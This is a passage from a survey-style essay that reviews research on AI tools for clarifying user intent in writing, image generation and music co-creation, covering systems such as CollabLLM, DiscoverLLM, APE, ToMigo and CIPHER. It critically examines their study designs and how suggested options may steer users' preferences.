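In CollabLLM's training, the article the simulated user wants is fixed before the first message. Wu and colleagues write that these users can represent people with evolving needs, but only what the user reveals changes. Suppose a woman starts an essay on optimism and, when the assistant asks about tone, realises that she wants to write about her father's last year. The question helped her, but in training, an essay that moved to a new subject would have less in common with the goal article and lose reward. The method rewards the model for recovering a goal, never for revising it. The same is true of the training on hidden photograph details, as M R and colleagues acknowledge.

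A fixed goal also makes questions look more useful than they are, because the simulated user can look up nearly every answer in the article. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated user that often can't answer. Its wishes form a tree from general to specific, for example from "unique tone" to "personal but composed" to "personally revealing but emotionally restrained". At first it can express only the general ones, so if the assistant asks what kind of unique tone it wants, it doesn't know. It discovers a more specific wish when a reply names that wish or shows an example of it, and sometimes after several near misses. The assistant earns one point for each wish discovered, minus a penalty of at most one point for a long reply.

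With this simulated user, CollabLLM was no better at creative writing than the base model it was trained from. It scored 37.3 out of 100 for discovery, compared with 38.2 for the base model and 42.4 for a DiscoverLLM model trained from the same base. CollabLLM mostly asked questions, while DiscoverLLM learned to alternate between offering different options and developing one of them. The test favors DiscoverLLM, which was trained with the same kind of simulated user, but Kim and colleagues report that their models also did at least as well as CollabLLM when tested with CollabLLM's own simulated user.

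The evidence from people is more limited. In a writing study with 75 participants, 84 percent of those using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent of those using its base model. With about 25 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. DiscoverLLM users also tended to finish sooner, though some found the options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised".

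In DiscoverLLM, the simulated user's wishes come from an existing text and can become more specific but never reverse, so the assistant can only lead the user toward preferences already in the tree. Kim and colleagues looked for reversals in their 75 real conversations and found a genuine change of mind in only four. That supports the assumption that wishes don't reverse for short pieces on assigned topics, which took people about 15 minutes. A novelist who has worked on a book for two years has more time and more reason to change her mind.

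When a user's goal changes, models can lose track of it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who added details, corrected earlier ones and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent, even though each conversation ended with the original problem fully stated. In an essay, which has no answer key, a leftover from an abandoned idea could go unnoticed.

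Some newer simulated users have preferences that depend on the conversation. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests assistants with simulated users who form some preferences only after the assistant brings up relevant information, and who would give up others if necessary. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the simulated user's beliefs, needs and trust change in response to what the assistant writes.

CollabLLM's simulated user doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, so it never gets better at prompting or drifts toward the assistant's style. Real users might put even less into their first prompts once they learn that the assistant always asks questions. The reward can't measure this change, because every simulated user is already instructed to start out vague.

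## Image tools that ask about intent and show what they inferred

CollabLLM's questions and the user's answers are both in words, which suits an essay better than a picture. The novelist recognised the style she wanted at once on her old paperbacks, but she could not have named it before she learned the term "screen print". Two systems from 2026 require users to put less into words. Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE) asks multiple-choice questions and illustrates each answer with a picture. ToMigo writes out a complete guess at what the user wants and lets them correct it.

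Some of the same researchers, mostly at Aalto University in Finland, worked on both systems. To compare what each system requires of a user, suppose the owner of a basement bar wants a poster for a jazz night. The example is invented, but the steps come from the two papers.

### How Adaptive Prompt Elicitation picks a question

The bar owner types "a poster for a jazz night". In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) represent what the system knows about her intent as a list, R, of features and their values. At first the list contains only what she typed, such as "format: poster" and "event: jazz night". Most of her intent is still unknown to the system. Her full intent is θ, the symbol also used for the person's goal in an assistance game.

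APE uses a language model to estimate the unknown part. Given R, the model proposes features that are relevant to this kind of picture and still open, such as facial expression and gaze direction for a portrait. The model also generates several complete intents that fit R. If nearly all of them share the same colours, the system treats the colours as almost settled. If the colours vary, it treats them as uncertain.

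The system then scores each possible question q about a feature v by its expected alignment utility gain (EAUG):

EAUG(q; R) = −α Σ p(sᵢ | v, R) log p(sᵢ | v, R)

Each sᵢ is one of the possible answers, and p is the probability that the user would choose it, estimated from the imagined intents. The weight α measures how much the feature affects the match between the picture and the intent. The rest of the formula is Shannon entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely. APE asks the question with the highest score, so it tends to ask about features that strongly affect the match and whose values it can't predict.

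Suppose the model imagines ten posters for the bar owner. With invented weights and logarithms to base 2, three possible questions would score as follows:

| Feature | Values in the ten imagined posters | Entropy | Weight α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main image | 4 saxophone, 3 singer, 2 piano, 1 abstract shapes | 1.85 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| Colours | 8 dark blue and gold, 2 red and black | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
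| Paper texture | 5 smooth, 5 grainy | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

APE would ask about the main image and show her one sample poster for each answer. To keep the samples comparable, it generates them with the same random seed and settings and changes only the feature in question. She clicks on the saxophone, or chooses "Other" and types something else. APE adds her answer to the list, the model comes up with new posters that fit the longer list, and the scoring starts again.

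The list stays on the screen, where she can edit or add to it. When she presses "Submit", a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to turn the list into a prompt, so she doesn't have to learn which wording that generator handles well.

The second row of the table shows a weakness of the rule. The question about colour scores low because the model predicts that jazz posters will be dark blue and gold. If the owner wants bright yellow, it is the question she most needs. The rule measures the model's uncertainty, which a stereotype reduces. The pragmatic tool had the same problem when it didn't ask what "moody" meant because it was too confident in its guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's guesses may reflect cultural and aesthetic biases, and that editing the list helps only users who notice them.

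### Asking at all, and asking the best question

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with simulated users on two benchmarks. They used 29 professional design tasks from the harder one, IDEA-Bench, including posters, logos and interiors. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a detailed hidden prompt as its brief. The researchers then measured how visually similar the final pictures were to pictures made from the hidden prompt, using DINOv2 and DreamSim, which the DALL-E team also used.

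| Method | DreamSim | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first prompt, unchanged | 0.554 | 0.471 |
| A language model rewrites the prompt without asking anything | 0.557 | 0.513 |
| A language model asks questions without the scoring rule | 0.611 | 0.596 |
| APE | 0.621 | 0.613 |

Rewriting alone achieved little. Ordinary questions produced 85 to 88 percent of APE's improvement over the first prompt. The scoring rule's further gain is small compared with the confidence intervals, which are about ±0.09 for DreamSim and ±0.14 for DINOv2. For posters, each way of asking scored better on one of the two measures. The rule may do more for speed, because APE's pictures improved faster in the first few rounds. On the other benchmark, DesignBench, which consists of 30 everyday pictures such as cartoons and artistic photographs, APE's improvement over the first prompt was smaller on both measures.

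The researchers then recruited 128 people through Prolific and gave each a loose assignment, such as designing a poster for an event or celebration. Half used APE, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Everyone had up to 15 minutes. Afterwards they used a seven-point scale to rate statements about Subramonyam and colleagues' three gaps and about how well the system helped them envision possible pictures.

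| Average rating | Own prompts | APE |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Instruction gap | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Intentionality gap | 3.88 | 4.91 |
| Envisioning overall | 4.81 | 5.59 |
| Total | 18.23 | 21.84 |

Wen and colleagues describe the 19.8 percent difference in the totals as higher perceived alignment. But most of the statements are about the system's help, such as whether it "helped me clarify what I wanted from the image". Only part of one statement is directly about whether the picture matched the person's aim. The study is good evidence that people felt better supported, and weaker evidence that they got the picture they wanted. It also compared APE with no questions, so it can't show whether people would notice the difference between the scoring rule and ordinary questions.

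Among people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave somewhat higher ratings than less frequent users, with average totals of 19.7 and 17.6. Among APE users, the two groups' totals were almost identical, at 21.8 and 21.9. APE may have spared less frequent users from having to learn some of what experienced users already knew, but the study was too small to confirm that experience made a difference.

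### ToMigo's graph of a design

With ToMigo (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the bar owner would start with a short brief and some reference images, perhaps a 1950s record sleeve, a photograph of the bar's red curtain and a flyer she likes. The system turns this material into a graph in which each node is a design decision and each link gives a reason why one decision supports another. The name refers to theory of mind, a person's ability to infer what someone else intends.

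To find out which kinds of decision the graph should contain, the researchers asked people to choose three images as inspiration for a birthday invitation and explain what a designer should take from each. They analysed 50 of these sets and identified ten types of node on four levels.

| Level | Types of node | Possible nodes for the jazz poster |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Subjective impression, function | Intimate; brings people in on Friday |
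| Concepts | Art style, narrative | 1950s record sleeve; a late night underground |
| Content | Motifs, composition, verbal elements | Saxophone; large title at the top; date and price |
| Stylistic features | Colours, typography, textures | Dark red and cream; heavy plain lettering; grainy paper |

The links mostly run upwards, from details to purposes. One might explain that dark red supports the intimate mood because it recalls the curtain.

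A language model that can read images makes a separate graph for each picture, then combines the graphs with the brief. Its instructions require a node for everything the brief mentions and at least one feature from every image. It also has to cite evidence from the images or text for what it includes, to discourage it from making things up. It treats repetition as a sign of intent, so if dark red appears in two of the owner's three pictures, it will probably choose that colour.

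The owner sees each node as a widget, a small panel with a description she can edit. An icon on the widget opens the reasons that connect it to other nodes. She can add or delete widgets, or lock one to stop the system from changing it. If she types a message such as "less gloomy", ToMigo works out which nodes to edit and then checks whether the others still fit.

ToMigo also asks clarifying questions to cover topics she hasn't mentioned and connect different levels of the graph. For example, it might ask how the lettering could make the evening feel intimate. The questions are open and come without sample pictures because Hegemann and colleagues wanted them to encourage reflection without suggesting an answer.

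To make the poster, ToMigo converts the visual nodes into a prompt and sends the prompt and her reference images to an image generator. After she edits the graph, she can generate a new poster, have ToMigo compare the existing poster with the graph and correct the differences, or apply a single widget to the existing poster.

| | APE | ToMigo |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner provides first | A short prompt | A brief, reference images or both |
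| What she does next | Picks one of several pictures for each question | Reads descriptions, corrects them and answers open questions |
| What she sees of the system's guesses | The features she stated or chose | All the decisions in the graph, including those the system inferred |
| What she can do about a wrong guess | Add the feature to the list once she notices the problem, probably in a picture | Edit the description before generating anything |

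With ToMigo, she could see before generating a poster that the system has inferred dark blue and gold. But she would have to read the colour widget, along with many others that may already be right.

### Testing the graph and the widgets

Hegemann and colleagues first tested whether the unedited graph matched people's ideas. Each of 120 participants described up to three designs, uploaded four to six reference images per design and listed at least four features the design should have. The system never received those lists. For each idea, the researchers generated one picture from the graph and another directly from the same brief and images. After exclusions, they had ratings for 280 ideas.

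People rated the graphs' overall match with their ideas at 4.22 out of 5 and individual nodes at 4.35. These scores are high, but a description such as "playful mood" is easy to agree with, and participants had no other graph for comparison. Pictures made from the graph scored 3.98 and those made without it 4.02, which were statistically equivalent to within 0.15 points. Since an accurate graph didn't improve the picture by itself, any advantage has to come from what users do with it.

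The researchers also compared the listed features with the briefs. They traced 84 percent to something the participant had stated or implied, but the other 16 percent were unrelated to the brief, contradicted it or were only weakly connected to it. Hegemann and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions change as people work with a generator, but participants wrote their lists before seeing any generated picture. The new features could have come from searching for reference images, or participants could have had them in mind all along and left them out of the brief.

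In the second study, 32 people brought ideas and reference images for their own designs. They spent up to 15 minutes using either ToMigo or an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1, which could also generate and edit pictures. The researchers excluded one person whose answers were contradictory. On the questionnaire about the three gaps and envisioning, only the capability gap showed a statistically significant difference. Participants' average agreement that the system helped them work out how to make the best possible design was 3.88 for ToMigo and 3.07 for the chat. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The researchers also tested several measures, so this result is less certain than its p-value of 0.01 suggests.

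APE did better on the same gaps, but its study was larger and its comparison was easier because the control group had no conversation to rely on. So the two sets of ratings can't show which system supports users better.

In interviews, one person described using the widgets as a checklist to confirm what the AI had understood, and changed "vivid" to "desaturated" when a picture came out too bright. Another locked the colours once they were right and then worked mostly on the details and content. One participant said he was more fluent when editing choices that the system had already written out than he would have been with "empty boxes". He explained that the word "composition" alone would not have led him to ask for a "foreground motif", which he could do by borrowing the system's vocabulary.

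Some participants found the number of widgets overwhelming, and one of them went back to typing in the chat. Another said he would have read them all given more time.

### Choosing pictures without writing

The bar owner could also mark pictures she likes instead of answering questions or writing descriptions. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called hierarchical relevance feedback. In each round, the user marks eight pictures as liked or disliked. An AI model classifies each picture by features from a fixed list of 26, and the system works out which features explain the choices.

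For a feature with separate categories, such as art style, the system calculates an odds ratio:

(liked with it × disliked without it) / (disliked with it × liked without it)

Suppose four of the eight posters are watercolours, and the owner likes three of those and one of the others. Each count starts at 1 to avoid division by zero, so the ratio is (4 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 4. In the next round the system will choose watercolour four times as often as a style with a ratio of 1, which means no preference either way. The system adds up the counts over all rounds and gives less weight to rounds in which nearly all the pictures shared the feature.

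Because the system counts each feature separately, over several rounds it can work out that the owner likes one poster for its layout and another for its colours. If it compared only whole pictures, her choices might seem contradictory. To keep this manageable, the system settles features in three stages: overall style and mood, then composition and lighting, and finally details such as contrast and texture.

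Wang and colleagues gave 15 people ten target pictures each. Participants needed an average of 11.20 rounds to get a satisfactory match with the team's method, compared with 13.93 with APPO, a rival method that uses a language model to infer preferences from the whole history of clicks. The researchers stopped every session at 15 rounds and counted failures as 15, so the true difference could be larger. Without the three stages, the team's method took 14.63 rounds.

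As in the DALL-E copying task, these participants knew exactly what they were looking for. In a second test, they followed their own taste and again needed fewer rounds than with APPO. But the method assumes that the user is moving toward one specific picture, so the researchers told them to keep their preferences stable throughout, an instruction the novelist would have broken when she removed the body.

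The fixed list of features is another constraint. It covers style, lighting and texture but not lettering, which matters a great deal on a poster. If the owner liked only posters with heavy plain letters, the system would have to attribute her choices to some other feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't consider features missing from the list, and suggest that a future version could add them during use.

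### Several readings of one request

APE asks the user to settle an ambiguity, while *AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) presents several possible interpretations for the user to explore. The Microsoft Research prototype turns parts of a prompt into objects that the user can move around the screen. A long press on a picture of a castle reveals "fragments" such as "tone: enchanting" and "style: illustration". The user can change a fragment, request alternatives or drag it onto another picture. A "generative container" shows four versions of a picture that differ in one respect. The bar owner could drop her poster into a container labelled "different decades" and compare four periods without naming any of them.

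Twelve people who used generative AI at least weekly tried these tools and two others after doing similar tasks in a chat. All 12 valued seeing the different parts of a request and seeing several results at once. One participant could tell from the fragments that the AI had interpreted part of a prompt differently than he intended. However, the researchers had asked every participant for an advantage of each tool, and they didn't measure whether the tools helped anyone make better pictures.

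### What the questions cost

APE users generated full pictures 4.9 times on average, compared with 8.1 times for people writing their own prompts. They also answered more than ten questions each, and the system generated a sample picture for every option. Wen and colleagues found no significant difference in mental demand, effort or frustration. APE appears to replace some of the work of rewriting prompts with a similar amount of work answering questions, which may still suit people who find pictures easier to judge than to describe. A few participants wanted the system to be faster.

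Clicking can take a long time too. At eight pictures a round, 11.2 rounds means judging about 90 pictures. Wang and colleagues' system also took about 32 seconds to prepare each round, or roughly six minutes of preparation in total. Riche and colleagues showed only a few fragments at a time to avoid "decision paralysis", but one participant still said typing was faster when she knew exactly what she wanted.

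A question is harder to answer when the user hasn't decided. APE users rated only 53 percent of the questions as useful, and some wished they could skip a question or go back. Suppose APE asks the bar owner whether the paper should look smooth or grainy, and she clicks "grainy" even though she doesn't care. The system records this as a requirement, just as it recorded the saxophone, and later questions and the final prompt build on it. The rule treats every answer as reliable, so it can't distinguish a preference from an arbitrary choice. A "no preference" button would help, although the paper in the image would still need some texture.

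ToMigo's locks come closer to making this distinction, because the system treats a locked widget as confirmed and can revise the rest. But an unlocked widget might mean that the owner is undecided, that she is satisfied but didn't bother to lock it, or that she never read it.

The options can also influence the answer. In psychology, "anchoring" is people's tendency to stay close to whatever they see first. In the APE study, people chose "Other" for only 31 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 users never chose it. The options may have covered what most people wanted, but some people may have settled for the nearest picture because "Other" required typing. Wen and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

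One APE user began with a 21-word request for a large, bright bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six images, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and strips of light under the furniture. The paper describes this as preference discovery, and another participant said that a question about lighting made her realise she cared about it. But the first user could equally have chosen pastel murals because they were the best of a few suggestions. If the system had offered bare brick and dark wood, the same user might have been just as satisfied with a very different room.

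A study could test this by randomly giving people with the same brief different sets of options. If their final pictures differed according to the options, even with "Other" always available, the options would be shaping the intent as well as revealing it. Asking people to write down what they wanted beforehand, as Hegemann and colleagues did in their first study, would show which of their original wishes survived. The second study, in which people used the widgets, didn't include such a list.

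Open prompting can also anchor users, because the first picture can influence them the way a set of options can. In the ToMigo study, one person using the ordinary chat started with a bar on a beach, but after seeing the generated design, decided that a bar there wasn't beautiful or realistic and accepted the system's version. APE's options at least show users that there is a choice to make. But the language model bases those options on its estimate of what people usually want, so they could lead many users toward the same few posters.

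### What image tools offered in late 2026

Some commercial tools let users specify a picture more precisely. Black Forest Labs developed FLUX.1, the image generator in the APE study. In October 2026, the company's page for a newer model, *FLUX 3 Image*, advertised a canvas on which users place each element and then edit the finished picture one box at a time, while everything else stays in place. The bar owner could use this direct control to move the saxophone without changing the title, but she would have to know where she wants the saxophone.

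Craiyon's *Free AI Image Generator* has separate fields for a reference picture, a style and things to exclude. The exclusion field may remind users of details they would have forgotten to mention, as a clarifying question does. The style field defaults to "Auto", which leaves one of the most important decisions about a poster to the tool.

OpenAI's *Image prompting*, a guide for software developers, teaches prompt-writing techniques with examples of generating and editing pictures. It helps readers adjust to OpenAI's models by showing them how to word their requests.

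Some commercial products also show what they have inferred. Riche and colleagues reported in 2025 that Adobe Firefly let users select tags, similar to fragments, from a side panel. OpenAI returns a revised prompt to developers. If an app displayed that prompt, the bar owner could find the dark blue and gold there too, but in the middle of a paragraph, whereas ToMigo shows the colours in their own widget.

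## Music co-creation: when intent takes shape during the work

The bar owner could point to the dark red in her reference pictures, but music gives a user much less to point to. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, note that anyone can see a smiling woman in the *Mona Lisa*, while a listener with no other information would struggle to say which passage of the *Moonlight Sonata* represents moonlight. (This team, at Zhejiang University in China, is not the one that made CollabLLM.)

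People tend to start from a story when they want music. Wu and colleagues asked 194 people, most of them amateurs, to describe a musical idea as they would to an AI system. Of the 181 clear answers, at least 94 told a story, such as "A whale falls and all things flourish", and at most 47 mentioned musical features such as rhythm.

Commercial tools accept such descriptions. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes how two of them, Suno and Udio, worked in early 2025. Suno turned a plain description into lyrics and style tags before it generated the song. Udio suggested popular tags and had a button that filled in a random prompt. A user could get a song without naming any musical features, but the tool then determined how to turn a description like the falling whale into sound.

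Wu and colleagues call the link between a story and a musical feature a remote association. People make this link in different ways, and a tool that returns only a finished song doesn't show how it made the link. The user may hear that something is wrong but be unable to tell where the tool's interpretation differs from her idea.

### From a butterfly to four instructions

To break this link into smaller steps, Wu and colleagues use schemas, a psychological term for basic patterns that people abstract from repeated experience and apply across the senses. A note can be high or low, and so can a shelf or someone's mood. The framework has five pairs, taken from perception experiments by Zhou Haihong:

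- high–low, which mainly corresponds to pitch
- fast–slow, which corresponds to tempo
- strong–weak, which corresponds to loudness
- soft–hard, which corresponds to timbre (the character of a sound) and to how smoothly or sharply a musician plays the notes
- tense–harmonious, which corresponds to harmony

One map links everyday qualities to these pairs, and a second links the pairs to musical features. The user works through both in five steps. The paper's own example starts with a child and a butterfly:

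| Step | What the user judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the story | What the music is about | A child is chasing a butterfly |
| Pick one or two theme words | What matters most in the story | Butterfly; joy |
| Name perceived qualities | What each theme is like | Delicate and agile; positive and relaxed |
| Match the qualities to schemas | Which end of a pair is closest | Weak and fast; high and harmonious |
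| Choose musical features | How the music should express each schema | Diminuendo (growing quieter), fast rhythm, higher pitch range, harmonic mode |

Another user could judge any of these steps differently. Someone who found the butterfly fragile rather than agile might end up with a slow piece. The last step also doesn't necessarily follow, since a delicate piece can stay quiet throughout rather than grow quieter.

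Read in reverse, the chain also explains finished music. Suppose the fast rhythm meant to express agility is too fast for the butterfly to seem light. The explanation shows the user which feature was meant to express which quality, so she can ask for a slower tempo instead of saying only that the music feels wrong.

### Testing the chain without a music tool

Wu and colleagues tested the steps as a way of thinking and did not build a working tool. In their first study, 188 people in China wrote music prompts for two of four themes: fire, plum blossom, an autumn poem and a train trip. Half watched a video about the framework and used its maps, while the other half had a reference sheet that explained musical terms and gave examples. Participants did not hear the music their prompts would have produced.

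On seven-point scales, people using the framework rated its effectiveness 0.30 points higher than the others rated the sheet's, and their sense of control 0.29 points higher. They rated ease of use 0.25 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They also took longer, particularly on the more complex themes.

People who used the maps wrote prompts with more specific terms, such as "crescendo" and "high register", where the others wrote phrases like "a powerful melody". But the researchers used word clouds to compare the wording and did not score the prompts. The maps also showed users particular musical terms. Wu and colleagues do not establish how much of the effect came from that vocabulary, from richer instructions or from the extra time.

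The second study tested the explanations. Sixty other people listened to eight AI-generated excerpts made from prompts in the first study. Half the excerpts used common associations, such as high and strong for fire, and half used rarer ones, such as fast and tense. Thirty listeners saw only the theme, and thirty also saw the chain from musical features back to the theme.

Listeners who saw the chain gave higher ratings for how well they understood the music and how well it fit the theme. The gain in understanding was larger for the unusual pieces, but the gain in fit was not reliably so (p = 0.075). One of the questions about understanding was why the author had created the music, which listeners could more or less learn from the explanation. Their suggestions for changes are more useful evidence. Listeners who had seen the chain more often named a feature to change and the quality it should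 express, while the others more often said that some element didn't suit the theme.

### Clarifying an intent and carrying it out

Wu and colleagues argue that most work on aligning AI with users' intent assumes that users start with a goal the system has to match. In music, they write, intent often takes shape as people express an idea, listen, compare and revise. They therefore divide creative alignment into two stages. The tool first helps users clarify what they want, and the AI then carries it out.

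This is a problem for any method that measures success as distance from a goal fixed at the start, as CollabLLM's training reward does. Suppose the user naming the butterfly's qualities realises that the part of the story she cares about is the child's disappointment when the butterfly gets away. A slow, low piece would now suit her. That piece would lose marks if it were scored against her first sentence, and the more the first stage had helped her, the lower the score might be.

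Some music systems are designed for the second stage alone. *MIRA* (2026) describes an agent that splits a request into short requirements, such as mood, rhythm and instruments, then checks the generated audio and rewrites the prompt to add what is missing. The agent's instructions require each new prompt to stay faithful to the original request. If the user has changed her mind, that rule would move the music back toward the happy butterfly she first asked for.

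A test can instead follow the goal as it changes. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that represents a request as a list of goals. The user adds, deletes or replaces goals during the conversation, and the benchmark scores the agent on the final list. If the user has replaced "joyful" with "disappointed", a joyful piece fails. But IntentFlux fixes these changes in advance, so the agent can't influence them, whereas a real tool might influence what its user wants.

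Some work should still be judged against a fixed goal. *PromptMap* (2025) distinguishes between artists who use an image generator to explore ideas, often starting from an abstract concept, and people in production who already have a picture in mind. A film editor who needs 30 seconds of fast music for a chase scene is closer to the second group.

It is also doubtful that clarification comes first. Wu and colleagues say that people form their intent partly by listening, yet participants in the first study had to finish their instructions without hearing any music. The team also interviewed 17 artists who work on commission, and most described creating and clarifying at the same time, adjusting the work as the client's wishes became clearer. *Live Music Models* (2025) reports something similar for a model that plays continuously while people change its prompts. Participants reacted to the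 stream and improvised with it, as they would with another musician. Clarifying and creating make more sense as jobs that a tool has to alternate between than as successive stages.

Even a clear intent may be hard to carry out. One participant found the live model "extremely accurate" with one or two prompts but less predictable with more. The butterfly example ends with four instructions, more than the one or two that worked well for this participant.

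### Clarification or steering

If a user works out what she wants by choosing from the tool's categories, those categories may have produced her answer. The five pairs offer ten choices, and the framework discourages choosing opposites, such as strong and weak, together. Someone who imagines a butterfly in a storm may want that contrast. Under the framework, she could keep both only if she couldn't avoid it, and she would then have to balance them when she chose musical features.

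Wu and colleagues found that people described each theme in many ways but mostly settled on one to three schemas. They suggest that shared perceptual structures may explain the convergence, but some convergence was inevitable because everyone had to choose from the same ten options.

They respond to the worry about steering by saying that the maps show plausible associations, not correct ones, and that users can revise or extend them. They also point out that people's choices varied. Most participants given the plum blossom thought of resilience, a meaning it has in Chinese culture, but they matched resilience to "hard", "high", "slow" or "strong" and then chose different musical features. This is good evidence that the maps don't push everyone toward the same piece. It can't show whether the maps pushed any one person away from the piece she would otherwise have wanted, because the study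 assigned the themes and didn't record what people imagined before they saw the maps.

Part of the difficulty is that an open detail can mean several things. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and distinguished three cases. Suppose a tool asks three users whether the butterfly's music should be high or low:

- The first already imagines a flute and simply hasn't mentioned it. If she ends up with a cello because the tool suggested one, a record of her original idea would reveal the change.
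- The second doesn't mind. Either answer will do, provided the tool doesn't treat it as a firm wish later.
- The third has no answer yet but isn't indifferent, and would accept some versions and reject others. She forms her preference by responding to what she hears, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

Wu and colleagues have the third user in mind, and she is the hardest to protect from steering. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike DiscoverLLM's simulated user, a real user who starts with no direction may construct her intent entirely through the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over it.

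Ram and colleagues use the term "candidate steering" for designs in which choosing among the system's suggestions determines what the user comes to want, so different suggestions would have led to a different intent. The term describes how the designs work, not a measured effect on users. The review also found that systems rarely record which parts of a shared intent came from the user, and almost never distinguish tentative wishes from firm ones. Over time, users may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

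### Why users' own reports don't settle it

One check is to ask users whether they felt in control. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 14 people redesign health apps with Figma Make, an AI tool that builds clickable interfaces from descriptions. On average, participants rated their control at 4.29 out of 5 and their agreement that the AI had pushed them in certain directions at 2.50.

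Participants' comments make those ratings harder to interpret. When one participant rejected a progress bar for tracking menstrual cycles, the tool proposed four alternatives, and she kept a feature she "wouldn't have actually thought of". Another objected when the tool added a setting that changed the exercise goal, and wanted it to ask first. People felt less in control when they disliked an addition, so a high control rating may mean only that they liked the suggestions. The same doubt applies to the control ratings in the music study.

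Bhat and colleagues also gave participants sticky notes and a survey of design priorities to structure their planning. One participant said the notes kept her on track, while another called the categories a "bubble" that encouraged deeper thinking inside them but little exploration outside. A schema map could easily have both effects on the same songwriter.

Satisfaction is no better as a test. In the songwriting study *Amuse* (2024), people were about as satisfied with their results from the new tool as with those from Aria, an existing tool that often made off-topic suggestions. Some enjoyed where those suggestions led, and the study concludes that people can be satisfied whether they keep to their original vision or depart from it.

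In the music study's second experiment, both groups of listeners heard the same recordings, so the explanation alone raised the ratings of fit. Reading that a low register expresses desolation may help a user recognise something she had meant by "autumn", but it may also lead her to accept a piece she would have rejected if she had only listened to it.

### Comparing the user with and without the tool

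Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences. They measure the shift at time t as:

Δ(t) = d(average preferences with the tool, average preferences under a baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 people using the schema maps want high-pitched butterfly music, compared with 40 of 100 using the sheet of musical terms. The maps have shifted the share by 30 percentage points. That establishes influence but doesn't show whether it was unwelcome, since a good music teacher also changes what students want. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education. For a commissioned song, it could be a composer who asks the client questions.

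They add a second condition, that the person should still endorse the outcome at the end and not prefer a readily available alternative. This can catch a choice the person made only to get past a question, but not thorough steering, because the tool may have changed the preferences she uses to judge the outcome. They haven't tested either condition or set the limits.

As with the options in image tools, randomly assigning the categories would give more direct evidence. Half the users could work with a map built from other pairs, such as near–far and rough–smooth, to see whether their butterfly pieces differed from the others'.

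For individual users, the simplest safeguard is a record of what they thought before they used the tool. *Diptych* (2026) applies this to reference listening, in which musicians compare a piece with an example they want to learn from. Twelve musicians first made their own judgements, then used an AI system and chose whether to keep, revise, withdraw or add to those judgements. Bhat and colleagues recommend saving the full history of prompts and results, and showing several interpretations of the first prompt before the user starts refining one.

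A tool could also show its assumptions before it makes anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) describes a system that does this to reduce anchoring. Participants in an exploratory study generally felt they had agency and control over the process but disagreed about ownership and authorship.

These records would let the third user see that "high" came from a map and "disappointed" came from her, and try the piece again with a different map. They would not give her an earlier preference to return to.

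## Writing assistants: learning the writer's style and changing it

People who write with an AI tool often leave a clearer record of what they want than people who make music with one, because writers can correct the draft directly. A writer who deletes "absolutely thrilled" from an email shows a preference without stating it. The sentences she leaves alone are harder to interpret, because she may have wanted them or just let them pass.

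### Learning from a writer's edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method called CIPHER that learns from such corrections while the language model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the novelist with the swimming-bath cover uses it for emails to her readers:

1. CIPHER searches her past tasks for the ones most similar to the new email.
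2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those tasks into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing".
3. The assistant drafts the email to fit that description.
4. She edits the draft.
5. If she changed more than a set amount, the language model writes a new description that would explain her edits, and CIPHER stores it with the task. If she changed less, CIPHER stores the description it had just used.

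The descriptions are in plain words, so a product could let her read and correct them.

The researchers measured success by how much editing remained. They used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Cutting "a truly chilling mystery" to "a mystery" adds about two tokens to the distance. The distance reflects effort but not importance, since changing "guilty" to "innocent" adds about as little as changing "big" to "large".

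In the main tests, GPT-4 played the user. Its hidden preferences depended on the source document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER cut total editing by 31 percent over 200 summary tasks and by 73 percent over 200 email tasks. An assistant given the true preferences cut it by 86 and 94 percent. Methods that inferred one preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20 to 35 percent. The novelist would likewise have more to edit if her assistant wrote to her accountant in the style she uses for readers.

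Three people also edited some of the output, but they followed preferences the researchers had assigned, so the study doesn't show whether CIPHER can work out what a real writer prefers.

### Which edits to learn from

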